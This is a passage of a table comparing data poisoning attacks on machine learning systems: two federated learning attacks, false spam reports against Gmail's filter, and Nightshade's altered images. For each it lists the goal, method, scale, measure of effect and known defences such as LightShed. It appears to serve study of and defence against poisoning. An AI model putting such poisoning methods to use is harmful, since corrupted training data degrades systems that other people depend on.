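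| Federated learning, small shifts | Availability | Coordinated updates from 20% of clients | Many rounds | Accuracy compared with a clean model | None of the averaging rules tested |
| Federated learning, prepared collapse | Availability | Updates that prepare the model for one harmful batch | Two passes through the data, then one step | Accuracy after that step | A strict limit on update size |
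| Gmail | Integrity, or availability if the filter becomes useless | False reports that spam is legitimate | Google has not published this | Spam that reaches inboxes | Google has not published this |
| Nightshade | Integrity, or availability if many artists use it | Altered pictures with correct captions | One training run | Pictures generated for the affected word | LightShed, which detects altered pictures |
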